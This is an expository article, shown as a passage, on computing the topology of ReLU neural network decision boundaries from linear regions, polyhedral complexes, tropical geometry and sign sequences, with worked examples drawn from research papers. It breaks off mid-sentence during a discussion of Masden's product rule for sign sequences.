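# Computing the topology of a neural network's decision boundary from its linear regions

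## Linear regions, decision boundaries and Betti numbers

A classifier assigns every possible input to a class, and its decision boundary is the set of inputs where the assignment switches. A neural network that uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, x), divides its input space into convex, flat-sided pieces called linear regions. On each region it computes a single affine function, that is, a linear function plus a constant, so its decision boundary also consists of flat pieces. Many other networks have curved boundaries, which one can plot or sample but rarely describe exactly. For a ReLU network, a computer can in principle determine from the weights alone how the flat pieces join, how many separate parts they form and whether any part closes up around a hole. These properties are topological, meaning that they survive stretching and bending.

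### The network as a function

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers of units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds the products and adds a constant, its bias. In a ReLU network every hidden neuron (one that lies between input and output) then replaces a negative result by zero. The output layer omits that step. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On Transversality of Bent Hyperplane Arrangements and the Topological Expressiveness*, write the whole network as a composition

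F = G ∘ F_m ∘ … ∘ F_1, with F_k = σ ∘ A_k,

where each A_k is an affine map, σ applies max(0, ·) to every coordinate, and G is the affine output map. With a single output, F turns an input into one number. A two-class classifier then needs only a threshold t: it answers "yes" where F is above t and "no" where F is below, and the decision boundary is the set where F equals t. Subtracting t from the output bias moves the threshold to 0, so it is enough to study the set F = 0.

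A network with two inputs and three hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

F(x, y) = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(y) + 3 ReLU(1 − x − y) − c, with c = 1.5.

The hidden neurons compute x, y and 1 − x − y before their ReLUs, the output weights are 1, 2 and 3, and the output bias is −c. A neuron is on where its value before the ReLU is positive. The first is on to the right of the line x = 0, the second above the line y = 0, and the third below the line x + y = 1. An input's activation pattern lists which neurons are on and which are off. All three are on at (0.2, 0.2), but the third is off at (1, 1) because its value before the ReLU is −1.

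As long as no neuron changes sign, each ReLU acts either as the identity or as the constant zero, and nothing nonlinear remains. Inside the triangle between the three lines every neuron is on, so

F = x + 2y + 3(1 − x − y) − 1.5 = −2x − y + 1.5.

The third neuron is off across the slanted side of the triangle, where F = x + 2y − 1.5. Only the third neuron is on in the quarter-plane where x and y are both negative, so F = −3x − 3y + 1.5 there. Neighbouring formulas agree on their common border. For instance, substituting y = 1 − x into either of the first two formulas gives 0.5 − x on the line x + y = 1. The graph of F is therefore a continuous surface of flat facets with creases along the three lines.

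The argument extends to deeper networks one layer at a time. Once the on and off states of the first layer are fixed, its outputs are affine functions of the input. Each neuron in the second layer then receives an affine function of the input, so the condition that it is on, or off, is one linear inequality. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the output. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They set the rows of the inactive neurons to zero and multiply out the rest to get one matrix and one constant vector. The six neurons give six inequalities that describe exactly the inputs for which this formula holds.

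### How many regions, and what counts as one

Three neurons allow 2³ = 8 patterns, but the example has only seven regions. The pattern "all off" never occurs, because it would require x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 and x + y ≥ 1 at the same point. No three lines can divide the plane into more than seven regions. The plane starts as one region, and lines in general position add one region for each line and one for each crossing, which makes 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that for n neurons in a single hidden layer and d inputs, the maximum number of regions is the sum of the binomial coefficients "n choose i" from i = 0 to the smaller of d and n. This maximum reaches 2ⁿ only if there are at least as many inputs as neurons. Special positions, such as parallel lines, lower the count. Sattelberg and colleagues discuss a two-neuron network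 whose neurons switch on along the parallel lines x + y = −1 and x + y = 0. These lines divide the plane into three regions instead of four, because the second neuron can never be on while the first is off.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature. Some refer to the network's activation patterns, while others refer only to the function it computes and can merge neighbouring patterns that share a formula. For a small network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)), the definitions give 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions. The convenient definition for computing boundaries is what Stargalla and colleagues call a proper activation region, the set of inputs with one activation pattern, provided that this set has the full dimension of the input space. A pattern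 that occurs only along a line in the plane therefore does not count. A proper activation region is always convex, and the inequalities that define it follow directly from the weights. In the running example the seven formulas all differ, so all six definitions give seven regions.

### Polyhedra that fit together

Here, a polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities (≤ or ≥), and it may be unbounded. A linear region together with its border is a polyhedron, and on that border one or more neurons have the value zero before their ReLU. A face of a polyhedron is the set of points where a hyperplane (a line in the plane, a plane in space) touches the polyhedron without cutting through it. Faces of dimension zero are vertices, and a face one dimension lower than the polyhedron is a facet. The triangle in the example has three facets, its sides, and three vertices.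 The quarter-plane x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 has two half-lines as facets and a single vertex at the origin.

The seven regions also meet only along whole sides or at corners. Three of the other six share a side with the triangle, and three share only a corner. A polyhedral complex is a finite collection of polyhedra, called cells, that fit together in this way. It contains every face of each cell, and any two cells that meet do so in a face common to both. A sheet of graph paper forms a polyhedral complex, but a brick wall does not, because each brick rests on two bricks in the course below and shares only half an edge with each, and half an edge is not a face.

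Grigsby and Lindsey proved that every ReLU network divides its input space into a polyhedral complex, which they call the canonical polyhedral complex, with F affine on each cell. In a network with one hidden layer, hyperplanes (straight lines in two dimensions) separate the cells, as in the example. Neurons in later layers add surfaces that bend where they cross those from earlier layers.

On each linear region, F has the form w · x + b, which determines the shape of the decision boundary there. If the slope vector w is not zero, the boundary is the part of the hyperplane w · x + b = 0 within the region. This part may be empty; otherwise it is normally a segment if there are two inputs and a flat polygon if there are three. If w is zero, F is constant on the region, so the region lies either entirely in the boundary or entirely off it. Because F is continuous, a segment that reaches the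 border of its region at a point meets the decision boundary in the neighbouring region there. The pieces form their own polyhedral complex. A linear region is different from a decision region, which is the set of all inputs in one class. The decision boundary can run through the middle of a linear region, and a decision region usually includes parts of many linear regions.

### Components, loops and cavities

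Topologists regard two shapes as the same if there is a homeomorphism between them, a one-to-one matching of their points that is continuous in both directions. A circle, an ellipse and the outline of a triangle are the same in this sense, so a ReLU network can match the topology of a circle even though it can only produce polygons. It would not match if it produced two separate closed curves, because a continuous matching cannot turn one piece into two.

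Betti numbers make such comparisons numerical. The number β0 counts the connected components of a shape, β1 its independent loops, β2 the cavities it encloses, and so on in higher dimensions. Formally, βk is the rank of the k-th homology group. This group consists of the shape's k-dimensional cycles, which are chains of cells with no boundary, and a cycle counts as zero if it bounds something one dimension higher within the shape. A circle has one independent loop, the full circuit, and contains no surface for that loop to bound, so β1 = 1. On a sphere, every loop bounds part of the surface, as the equator bounds the northern hemisphere, so β1 = 0. The sphere's whole surface is a two-dimensional cycle that bounds nothing, because the interior is not part of the shape, so β2 = 1. *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) gives these values along with several others.

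| Shape | β0 | β1 | β2 | Euler characteristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled disc | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two separate closed curves | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sphere (surface only) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Torus (surface only) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The Euler characteristic in the last column is the alternating sum β0 − β1 + β2 − …. For a shape made of finitely many bounded cells, it also equals the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of two-dimensional faces, and so on. The outline of a triangle gives 3 − 3 = 0, and the surface of a cube, which is topologically a sphere, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. (Unbounded shapes need an extra point at infinity before this count can be matched with the Betti numbers.) The count takes little computation because it ignores which cells touch each other, but this also means it can't distinguish a circle, two circles and a torus,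 which all have Euler characteristic 0. Computing the Betti numbers requires knowing how the cells are attached.

A decision region and its boundary can have different Betti numbers, so it matters which ones are quoted. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" in the ring between two concentric circles. The ring is one piece with one hole, so β0 = β1 = 1, while its boundary is two circles, with β0 = β1 = 2. The topology of the boundary also doesn't determine the topology of the decision regions. Two circles side by side are homeomorphic to two nested circles, but the side-by-side circles enclose two discs, while the nested ones enclose a disc and a ring. Grigsby and Lindsey acknowledge that homeomorphism is a very coarse standard of comparison because it ignores volume and shape. They defend it as a first pass because it preserves the most basic global features of a data set, such as the number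 of its components.

### From decision regions to exact boundaries

Researchers studied the pieces of a classifier's decision regions well before they computed Betti numbers. Melnik and Pollack (1999) extracted exact decision regions from networks of threshold units, whose output jumps from 0 to 1. Such a network is constant on each cell formed by its first layer's hyperplanes, so its decision boundary runs along those hyperplanes instead of crossing the cells. One of their networks had 40 hidden neurons and predicted whether the S&P 500 share index would rise or fall the following month. It was right on more than 80% of its data, but it had 28 decision regions in the part of the input space where the training data lay, most of them tiny. They surmised from this fragmentation that it would not generalize well. *Decision Region Connectivity Analysis* (Melnik, 2002) then proposed a way to study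 the connectivity of decision regions in any type of classifier, using an amount of computation that does not depend on the input dimension.

According to *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Ergen and Grillo, 2024), Bianchini and Scarselli (2014) were the first to use Betti numbers to measure the complexity of a neural network's decision regions, in *On the Complexity of Neural Network Classifiers*. They took the set of inputs with a nonnegative output and added up all its Betti numbers. They illustrate Betti numbers with printed letters: B is one component with two holes, D has one hole, and I has none. (Their introduction also lists β1 = 1 for the sphere, but the correct value is 0.) The networks they analysed had smooth activations such as the arctangent, so there were no linear regions to enumerate, and their theorems bound the Betti numbers across classes of networks.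 Grigsby and Lindsey set out the polyhedral framework for ReLU networks, which makes it possible to determine much of an individual network's topology from its weights. Masden (2022), in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions*, turned that framework into a working algorithm for cells of every dimension.

These methods are used to find a boundary's dimension, how many pieces it has, and how its faces fit together. The dimension is not always one less than the number of inputs. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) is zero on an entire quarter-plane, and |x| + |y|, which four hidden neurons compute exactly, is zero at a single point. The pieces have to be counted because flat segments in different regions may belong to one curve or to several. The way the faces fit together determines the loops and cavities, and a list of the linear regions is not enough to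 work it out. Masden proved that two networks can have exactly the same activation patterns in their linear regions and still have decision boundaries with different topology.

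## How the layers build the complex and fix the boundary's dimension

One extra neuron in the running example is enough to show how a second layer produces borders that bend. This fourth neuron receives the outputs of the first three with weights 1, 2 and 3 and has bias −1.5. Before its ReLU, it computes

z = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(y) + 3 ReLU(1 − x − y) − 1.5.

The new neuron switches between on and off where z = 0, and the position of that border depends on which of the first three neurons are on. Because z has the same formula as F with c = 1.5, the border has the same shape as the original network's decision boundary.

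### Borders that bend

Inside each of the seven regions z is affine, so its zero set there is a straight segment or nothing. Four regions contain a segment:

| Region | z | Where z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x > 0, y > 0, x + y < 1 (the triangle) | 1.5 − 2x − y | (0.75, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) |
| x > 0, y > 0, x + y > 1 | x + 2y − 1.5 | (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 0) |
| x > 0, y < 0, x + y > 1 | x − 1.5 | (1.5, 0) to (1.5, −0.5) |
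| x > 0, y < 0, x + y < 1 | 1.5 − 2x − 3y | (1.5, −0.5) to (0.75, 0) |

In the other three regions z is at least 0.5. The four segments join end to end into a quadrilateral, with z negative inside it and positive outside.

Grigsby and Lindsey call such a set a bent hyperplane, a term they take from Boris Hanin and David Rolnick. It consists of all inputs that the earlier layers map to an ordinary hyperplane in the space of the previous layer's outputs. Here that hyperplane is the plane u + 2v + 3w = 1.5, where u, v and w are the outputs of the first three neurons. The output neuron has a zero set of the same kind, but Grigsby and Lindsey leave it out of the arrangement because no ReLU follows it and F has no crease there.

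In any region, the slope vector of z is the sum of the contributions of the neurons that are on. Each contribution is the neuron's slope vector times its outgoing weight. The third neuron contributes 3 · (−1, −1) = (−3, −3). A path that leaves the triangle across the line x + y = 1 switches this neuron off, so the slope vector changes from (−2, −1) to (1, 2) and the border of the fourth neuron turns. The contribution that disappears is perpendicular to the line x + y = 1, so z does not jump there and the two segments meet. After three more crossings, the slope vector returns to (−2, −1) and the curve closes.

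A bent line can form a closed loop because it can turn at every crossing, whereas a straight line must extend to infinity. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, show another closed example, also with three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. Their bent hyperplane is a ring of six segments around the central triangle. It cuts each of the six outer regions in two and leaves the triangle whole, so seven regions become thirteen. The quadrilateral above cuts only four regions and produces eleven.

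A bent hyperplane can also consist of separate pieces. If four first-layer neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), a second-layer neuron can compute |x| − |y| − 1, which is zero on two V-shaped curves, one on the left and one on the right. The vertical axis separates them, because the value there is −|y| − 1, which is never above −1. Small changes to the weights leave the value on that axis negative, so the curves stay separate. The hyperplane is in one piece in the four-dimensional space of first-layer outputs, but the first layer maps the input plane onto a folded surface that meets the hyperplane in two separate pieces.

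### The canonical complex, layer by layer

Grigsby and Lindsey build the canonical polyhedral complex layer by layer. The first layer's hyperplanes divide the input space into cells. The second layer's hyperplanes divide the space of first-layer outputs into cells. The construction then intersects every existing cell of the input space with the set of inputs that land in each of these new cells, and each later layer repeats the procedure on the result. In *Local and Global Topological Complexity Measures of ReLU Neural Network Functions*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Masden (2022) describe the same complex as an overlay. Each layer divides the input space according to the signs of its neurons, and the complex consists of all the intersections of these divisions.

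Grigsby and Lindsey's first theorem, that the result is a polyhedral complex with F affine on each cell, follows by induction on the layers. The earlier layers act as one affine map on each existing cell, so requiring a new neuron to be zero or positive adds one linear condition to the cell, and the result is again a polyhedron. Neighbouring pieces still fit along whole faces because the new neuron's value is continuous, so it vanishes at the same points of a common face whichever of the two cells is used to compute it.

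The complex depends on the network's neurons as well as on the function it computes. *Toric Geometry of ReLU Neural Networks* (Fu, 2025) gives a network for max(0, x, y) whose first layer computes ReLU(y), ReLU(−y) and ReLU(x − y). The second layer's single neuron combines these with weights 1, −1 and 1 to get y + ReLU(x − y), which is max(x, y), and then applies its own ReLU. The lines y = 0 and x = y divide the plane into four wedges. The second-layer neuron's input, max(x, y), is zero on an L-shaped curve made of the half-lines {x ≤ 0, y = 0} and {x = 0, y ≤ 0}. The first half-line lies on an existing border and the second splits one wedge, which makes five full-dimensional cells, although the output has only three different formulas on them.

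### When a bent hyperplane is too thick

A bent hyperplane can have the same dimension as the input space, rather than one less like an ordinary hyperplane. Grigsby and Lindsey give an example with two inputs, x and y. The first layer computes u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(y), and a second-layer neuron adds them with bias 0. In the space of first-layer outputs, this neuron's hyperplane is the line u + v = 0. The first layer maps every input with x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0 to the origin, which lies on this line, so the bent hyperplane is a whole quarter-plane.

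Two conditions rule out such accidents. A network is generic if the hyperplanes within each layer are in general position, meaning that any p of them meet in a set p dimensions smaller than the space, or not at all if p exceeds the space's dimension. The three lines of the running example satisfy this because any two cross at a point and no point lies on all three. A network is transversal if no neuron is constantly zero on any cell, including a single vertex, that the earlier layers have produced.

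By Grigsby and Lindsey's second theorem, the full-dimensional cells of a transversal network's complex are the regions left after removing all bent hyperplanes, together with their borders. The bent hyperplanes contain exactly the cells of lower dimension. The proof again adds one layer at a time. By transversality, the zero set of a new neuron meets each existing region only in a piece of dimension n − 1, so it cannot fill any of them. Conversely, a new cell of lower dimension either lies on an older border or runs through the interior of a region, where only the zero set of a new neuron can have created it.

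Their third theorem is that almost every choice of weights and biases gives a network that is both generic and transversal. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so weights and biases drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability one. To prove transversality, Grigsby and Lindsey fix the earlier layers and consider one cell at a time. Varying a new neuron's weights and bias can give it any value at a given point of the cell. The classical parametric transversality theorem then implies that, for almost every choice, the neuron's zero set either cuts properly through the cell or misses it. Since there are finitely many cells and neurons, the exceptions together still have measure zero.

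If a neuron is constant on some cell, with value v before the bias is added, it vanishes there only if its bias is exactly −v. A finite complex has finitely many such cells, so for each choice of weights, only finitely many biases make the neuron vanish on one of them.

The theorem does not cover networks whose weights obey special rules. In Fu's setting, for example, all biases are zero, so every neuron is zero at the origin. Such a network is not transversal if its earlier layers have a vertex there. Rounding weights to a few allowed values can also produce exact coincidences that would not occur with random real weights.

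### The dimension of the decision boundary

The same idea applies to the threshold of the whole network. A cell is flat if F is constant on it, so every vertex is flat. Grigsby and colleagues show that a threshold fails to be transversal exactly when F takes that value on a flat cell. Since the complex has finitely many cells, only finitely many thresholds fail. Grigsby and colleagues also show that for a generic, transversal network with n inputs, the boundary at a transversal threshold is either empty or has dimension n − 1.

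To see why, take any point of the boundary and any linear region that contains it or borders on it. F is not constant on this region, so the equation F = t defines a hyperplane. If the hyperplane only touched the region along a face, F would equal t on that whole face, making it a flat cell with the forbidden value. The hyperplane must therefore pass through the region's interior, where it cuts out a piece of dimension n − 1. By the same argument, the boundary never passes through a vertex of the complex. It crosses edges at interior points, and these crossings are the boundary's vertices.

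If the threshold is transversal, the boundary also has no loose ends or branches. Grigsby and colleagues show that near any point inside a non-flat cell, one can choose piecewise linear coordinates in which F is a constant plus the last coordinate. Near such a point, the boundary is therefore a single sheet, possibly creased, with one class on each side.

In the running example, the only flat cells are the three corners of the triangle. Without the constant c, the network's value is 1 at (1, 0), 2 at (0, 1) and 3 at (0, 0), so the threshold 0 is non-transversal only when c is 1, 2 or 3. For c = 2 and c = 3, the boundary runs through a vertex of the complex but is still a closed polygon. The boundary's dimension can therefore change at a non-transversal threshold, but it does not always do so.

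The dimension does change at c = 1. Write s = x + y − 1. For x ≥ 0 the formula then simplifies to

F = |y| + ReLU(s) + 2 ReLU(−s).

No term is negative, so F is never negative, and F = 0 requires y = 0 and s = 0. The only solution is (1, 0). For x < 0, F is greater than 1. The boundary is therefore a single point, with dimension 0 instead of 1.

Equal output weights can make the dimension too large instead. Consider

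ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(1 − x − y) − 1.

Inside the triangle all three neurons are on, and the sum is x + y + (1 − x − y) − 1 = 0. The sum is positive in the other six regions: x + y − 1 in the region across the slanted edge where x and y are positive, −y directly below the triangle, −x directly to its left, and −x − y, x − 1 and y − 1 in the remaining three. The boundary is therefore the entire closed triangle, which has dimension 2. A threshold of 0.1 would make the boundary a hexagon around the triangle, and a threshold of −0.1 would make it empty.

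This requires several coincidences. With output weights a, b and d and output bias −c, the function on the triangle is

(a − d)x + (b − d)y + d − c.

It is constant only if a = b = d, and it is zero only if c = d as well. A small random change to the four numbers breaks at least one of these equalities.

Flat regions themselves are not rare, however, because F is constant wherever all the neurons of one layer are off, and such regions often persist under small changes to the weights. Grigsby and colleagues show that in a single generic layer, this is the only way for all the outputs to stay constant on a cell larger than a vertex. In deeper networks, a neuron can be on throughout a flat cell. For example, if the first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), and the second computes ReLU(x) + 1, the result is 1 on the whole half-plane x ≤ 0. A flat region can affect the boundary's dimension only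 if F equals the threshold there.

### More than two classes

A classifier with m classes usually has m outputs, or scores, F₁, …, F_m, and picks the class with the highest score. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores tie. A tie between lower scores does not count, because another class has the highest score there.

All the scores use the same hidden neurons, so they are affine on the same linear regions. Within one region, the inputs assigned to class i satisfy Fᵢ − Fⱼ ≥ 0 for every other class j. These inequalities are linear, so they divide the region into convex pieces, at most one per class. The border between the pieces of classes i and j lies in the hyperplane Fᵢ = Fⱼ and ends where another score equals Fᵢ and Fⱼ.

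The simplest case has no hidden neurons and the three scores 0, x and y. The boundary consists of three half-lines from the origin. Scores 0 and x tie for first place on {x = 0, y ≤ 0}, 0 and y tie on {y = 0, x ≤ 0}, and x and y tie on {x = y ≥ 0}. All three scores are equal at the origin, so the sheets meet there at a junction.

For any pair of classes, Fᵢ − Fⱼ is a ReLU network with one output, so the results on dimension apply to it, and each sheet has dimension n − 1 for almost all weights. A three-way tie imposes two equations instead of one, so junctions normally have dimension n − 2. In the plane, these are points. In three dimensions, they are curves made of straight segments, which can meet at isolated points where four scores tie. A multi-class boundary can therefore branch even for generic weights, unlike the boundary of a two-class network at a transversal threshold.

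Thick ties can occur here too. Where all neurons in the last hidden layer are off, each score equals its output bias. If the network has no output biases, all scores are zero there, so all classes tie throughout the region.

Many classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it does not move the boundary. Likewise, a two-class network that applies a sigmoid and compares the result with 0.5 has the same boundary as one that compares the raw score with 0.

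### Layers other than ReLU

The construction needs each layer to be piecewise linear, and several common components satisfy this.

| Component | What it computes | Effect on the pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, average-pooling | An affine map | No new borders |
| Leaky ReLU | max(x, αx), with 0 < α < 1 | A border at x = 0, with slope α on the negative side |
| Max-pooling, maxout | The largest of several values | Borders where the largest two values tie |
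| Sigmoid, tanh | A smooth S-shaped curve | Not piecewise linear |
| GELU | x times the normal cumulative distribution function at x | Not piecewise linear |
| Softmax attention | Averages with weights from exponentials of products of the inputs | Not piecewise linear |

A convolution is a matrix multiplication in which many weights are zero and many others are equal. It therefore keeps the pieces flat, but such matrices have measure zero among all matrices of the same size. The theorem about almost all weights covers fully connected networks without skip connections, so convolutional networks need a separate proof. A network with leaky ReLUs has fewer regions where its output is constant, because its neurons never switch off completely.

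### The tropical description

A second description of the boundary starts from the function and does not track individual neurons. Tropical algebra replaces addition by the maximum and multiplication by ordinary addition. A tropical polynomial is then a maximum of finitely many affine functions, called its terms, and a tropical quotient is an ordinary difference. Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018), in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that ReLU networks with integer weights compute exactly the differences f − g of two tropical polynomials. Restricting to integer weights loses little generality, since real weights can be approximated by fractions and the denominators cleared.

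The conversion works layer by layer. Suppose each output of one layer already has the form f − g, with f and g convex. The next neuron multiplies these outputs by its weights. A positive weight keeps f and g in their places, and a negative weight swaps them, so the weighted sum is again a difference h − k of two convex functions. The bias goes into h. The ReLU then gives

max(h − k, 0) = max(h, k) − k,

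which has the same form. With extra work, Zhang and colleagues note, the approach extends from ReLU to max-pooling and maxout, but not to tanh or the sigmoid.

In the running example, 3 ReLU(1 − x − y) equals 3 max(1, x + y) − 3x − 3y. With c = 1.5 this gives F = f − g, where

f = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(y) + 3 max(1, x + y) and g = 3x + 3y + 1.5.

When multiplied out, f is the maximum of eight terms, one for each way of choosing one alternative from each of its three parts. For example, the term x + 2y + 3 is the largest on the triangle. The other function, g, has a single term.

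The boundary F = 0 is the set where f = g, so at each boundary point a term of f and a term of g tie for the maximum. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the boundary lies in the tropical hypersurface of max(f, g), the set of points where at least two terms attain the maximum. The hypersurface is usually larger than the boundary, because two terms of f can also tie with each other. In the example, it consists of the quadrilateral and the parts of the three original lines outside it. Zhang and colleagues also bound the number of connected negative regions by the number of linear regions of g. In the example, g has only one linear region, so the inputs with negative output form a single connected region.

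Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar (2024), in *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks*, identify which part of the hypersurface is the boundary. They mark each region of max(f, g) with a plus if a term of f is largest there and with a minus if a term of g is. The boundary consists of the walls between plus and minus regions. They also plot the slope vector of each term as a point and join two points with an edge if their regions share a wall. The edge is perpendicular to that wall. In the example, g has slope (3, 3), and edges connect it to (1, 2), (4, 5), (4, 3) and (1, 0), one for each side of the quadrilateral. The edge from (1, 2) to (3, 3) has direction (2, 1), which is perpendicular to the side 2x + y = 1.5.

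Special thresholds create exceptions here too. For the function that vanishes on the whole triangle, the conversion gives g = x + y + 1, and f contains the same term. Inside the triangle, this term is larger than every other. Zhang and colleagues count identical terms only once, so under their definition the interior of the triangle is not part of the hypersurface, although it is part of the boundary. Their inclusion therefore needs the extra condition that F is not zero on a set of full dimension. In the running example with c = 1, the region of g shrinks to the point (1, 0). No wall separates a plus from a minus, so the description by walls misses the boundary's only point.

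A network with two output scores fits the same scheme. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Decision Boundaries of Neural Networks*, treat a network with one hidden layer and outputs f₁ − g₁ and f₂ − g₂. The outputs are equal where f₁ + g₂ = f₂ + g₁, so the boundary lies in the tropical hypersurface of the maximum of these two sums. For networks without biases, they compute the convex hull of all the slopes directly from the weights, and its edges determine the directions in which pieces of the boundary can run. They prune networks by removing weights in a way that changes the hull's shape as little as possible.

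The tropical form of a deep network quickly becomes too large to write out term by term. For two hidden layers of ten neurons each, Brandenburg and colleagues' bound on the number of terms that the layer-by-layer conversion needs for g is 2²¹⁰. The same network has twenty hidden neurons, so it has at most 2²⁰ activation patterns, or about a million. They point out that most individual functions have much shorter tropical forms than the conversion gives, but a shorter form has to be found separately for each network. The canonical complex avoids this expansion because it contains only the combinations of neuron states that some input produces.

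## Recording faces by their signs and computing Betti numbers

In a 2022 work, Masden used a pair of small networks to prove that activation patterns do not always determine the boundary's topology. Masden's method therefore also records the signs of the lower-dimensional cells, beginning with the vertices. The *SIAM Journal on Applied Algebra and Geometry* published the work in June 2025.

### Two networks with the same regions

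Each of Masden's two networks has two inputs, one layer of four hidden neurons and one output. Every region gets a list of five signs, one for each hidden neuron and one for the output, so a linear region that the decision boundary cuts in two gets two lists, one for each part. Both networks produce the same 17 lists, but one decision boundary is bounded and the other extends to infinity.

Masden's own weights are in an online code repository. The following function produces the same 17 lists, with a = 3 for a bounded boundary and a = 1.5 for an unbounded one:

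F(x, y) = 2 ReLU(−x) + a ReLU(−y) + 2 ReLU(x + y − 1) − ReLU(4 − x − 2y).

The lines of the first three neurons enclose the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and all three neurons are off inside it. The fourth neuron is on in the triangle and switches off beyond the line x + 2y = 4, which passes above and to the right. The four lines make 11 regions. The output is negative throughout the triangle and positive in all four regions beyond the fourth line. It takes both signs in each of the six remaining regions, which surround the triangle, so each of those gives two lists. The total is 1 + 4 + 12 = 17 lists for either value of a.

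With a = 3, the boundary passes through the six surrounding regions in turn and closes into a hexagon with corners (2, 0), (0, 1.5), (−2/3, 5/3), (−4, 0), (0, −4) and (2.5, −1.5). The corner (0, −4) lies on the half-line x = 0, y < 0, which separates the region directly below the triangle from the quarter-plane where x and y are both negative. On this half-line

F = (a − 2)|y| − 4.

With a = 1.5 this is always negative, so the boundary cannot cross. It still enters the regions on both sides and cuts each in two, and the list of region signs is the same as before. In the quarter-plane it follows |x| = 4 + |y|/2, and below the triangle it follows x = 4 + |y|/2, so its two ends run off to infinity without meeting. The hexagon is topologically a circle, with β1 = 1, while this open curve is topologically a line, with β1 = 0.

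This example also contradicts a common description of which regions are neighbours. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey, states that two regions share a facet if and only if their activation patterns differ in exactly one neuron. Gaines and Bi give the same rule for the connectivity graph, which has a node for each region and an edge for each shared facet. The rule is correct for one hidden layer, because a straight path between two regions that differ in one neuron crosses only one line. It can fail when a border bends. If we treat the output as one more neuron, then the two regions on either side of x = 0, y < 0 each have a part where F is positive, and these parts differ only in the sign of the first neuron. With a = 3 they share the half-line below (0, −4), but with a = 1.5 they do not touch. Only one direction of the rule holds in general, which is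 that regions sharing a facet differ in one sign.

### Signs for cells of every dimension

A sign sequence gives the sign (+, 0 or −) of every neuron's value before its ReLU on the interior of a cell, such as a region, edge or vertex. Masden (2024), in *Accessing the Topological Properties of Neural Network Functions*, attributes sign sequences to the theories of hyperplane arrangements and oriented matroids. The output counts as the last neuron because the decision boundary consists of the cells where the output's sign is 0.

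In the running example with c = 1.5, the sequence lists the signs of x, y, 1 − x − y and F. The lines y = 0 and x + y = 1 meet at the point (1, 0), where F = −0.5, so this point is a vertex with signs (+, 0, 0, −). The decision boundary cuts the triangle into a part with signs (+, +, +, +) and a part with signs (+, +, +, −), and the segment between them has signs (+, +, +, 0).

No two cells of a ReLU network have the same sign sequence. Masden proves this by following the layer-by-layer construction of the complex, in which each layer's signs narrow the choice to a single convex cell. Bent borders without this layered structure don't guarantee unique sequences. In Masden's example, three piecewise linear curves divide the plane into 61 cells (14 vertices, 30 edges and 17 regions), but there are only 3³ = 27 sequences of three signs, so some cells must share a sequence.

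For almost all weights, the number of zeros in a cell's sign sequence equals its codimension, which is the number of input dimensions minus the cell's dimension. With two inputs, a region has no zeros, an edge has one and a vertex has two.

The rule about zeros needs a stronger condition than transversality. Suppose a second layer contains the neuron z from the previous section, which has the same formula as F, and another neuron that computes ReLU(x) − 0.75. The zero set of each crosses the line y = 0 properly, but both cross it at (0.75, 0). Three neurons are then zero at one point in the plane, even though the network is generic and transversal. Masden calls a network supertransversal if it has no coincidences of this kind. More precisely, each layer maps the cells of its own hyperplane arrangement into a space that the later layers divide into cells. Wherever an image meets one of those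 later cells, the directions along the two must together span the whole space. In this example, the first layer's output space is three-dimensional, but the image of the line y = 0 near the crossing and the intersection of the two second-layer planes are each one-dimensional, so together they can't span it. Shifting the biases slightly removes the coincidence, and Masden proved that almost every choice of weights and biases gives a supertransversal network.

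### From the vertices to every face

Replacing one zero in a sign sequence with + or − gives a cell one dimension higher that has the original cell as a facet. For example, the point (0.75, 0) has the signs (+, 0, +, 0). Replacing the first zero gives (+, +, +, 0) and (+, −, +, 0), the two boundary segments that meet at the point. Replacing the second gives (+, 0, +, +) and (+, 0, +, −), the pieces of the x-axis on either side of it. Replacing both zeros gives the four regions around it.

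All of these cells exist because, in a network with n inputs, the n bent hyperplanes through a vertex cross there like coordinate axes, possibly with bends. Masden proves this by assuming that some neuron is zero at the vertex and positive or zero along every edge from it, then deriving a contradiction from the earliest such neuron. Before this neuron is added, the vertex lies in the interior of some larger cell, and the neuron is affine on that cell. An affine function that is zero at an interior point and never negative must be zero on the whole cell, which transversality rules out. Each zero can therefore become + along one edge and − along another.

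A product rule gives the remaining cells. The product of the sign sequences of cells C and D, in that order, keeps each nonzero sign of C and replaces each 0 with the corresponding sign of D. Masden proved that in a supertransversal network this product is always the sign sequence of an existing cell, and that C is either that cell or one of its faces.

For straight lines this is easy to picture, since the product is the first cell that a traveller enters on leaving C in a straight line towards D. Bent borders can break that picture. Suppose C is the vertex (0.75, 0) and D is the part of the x-axis with x > 1.5, which has signs (+, 0, −, +). The product is

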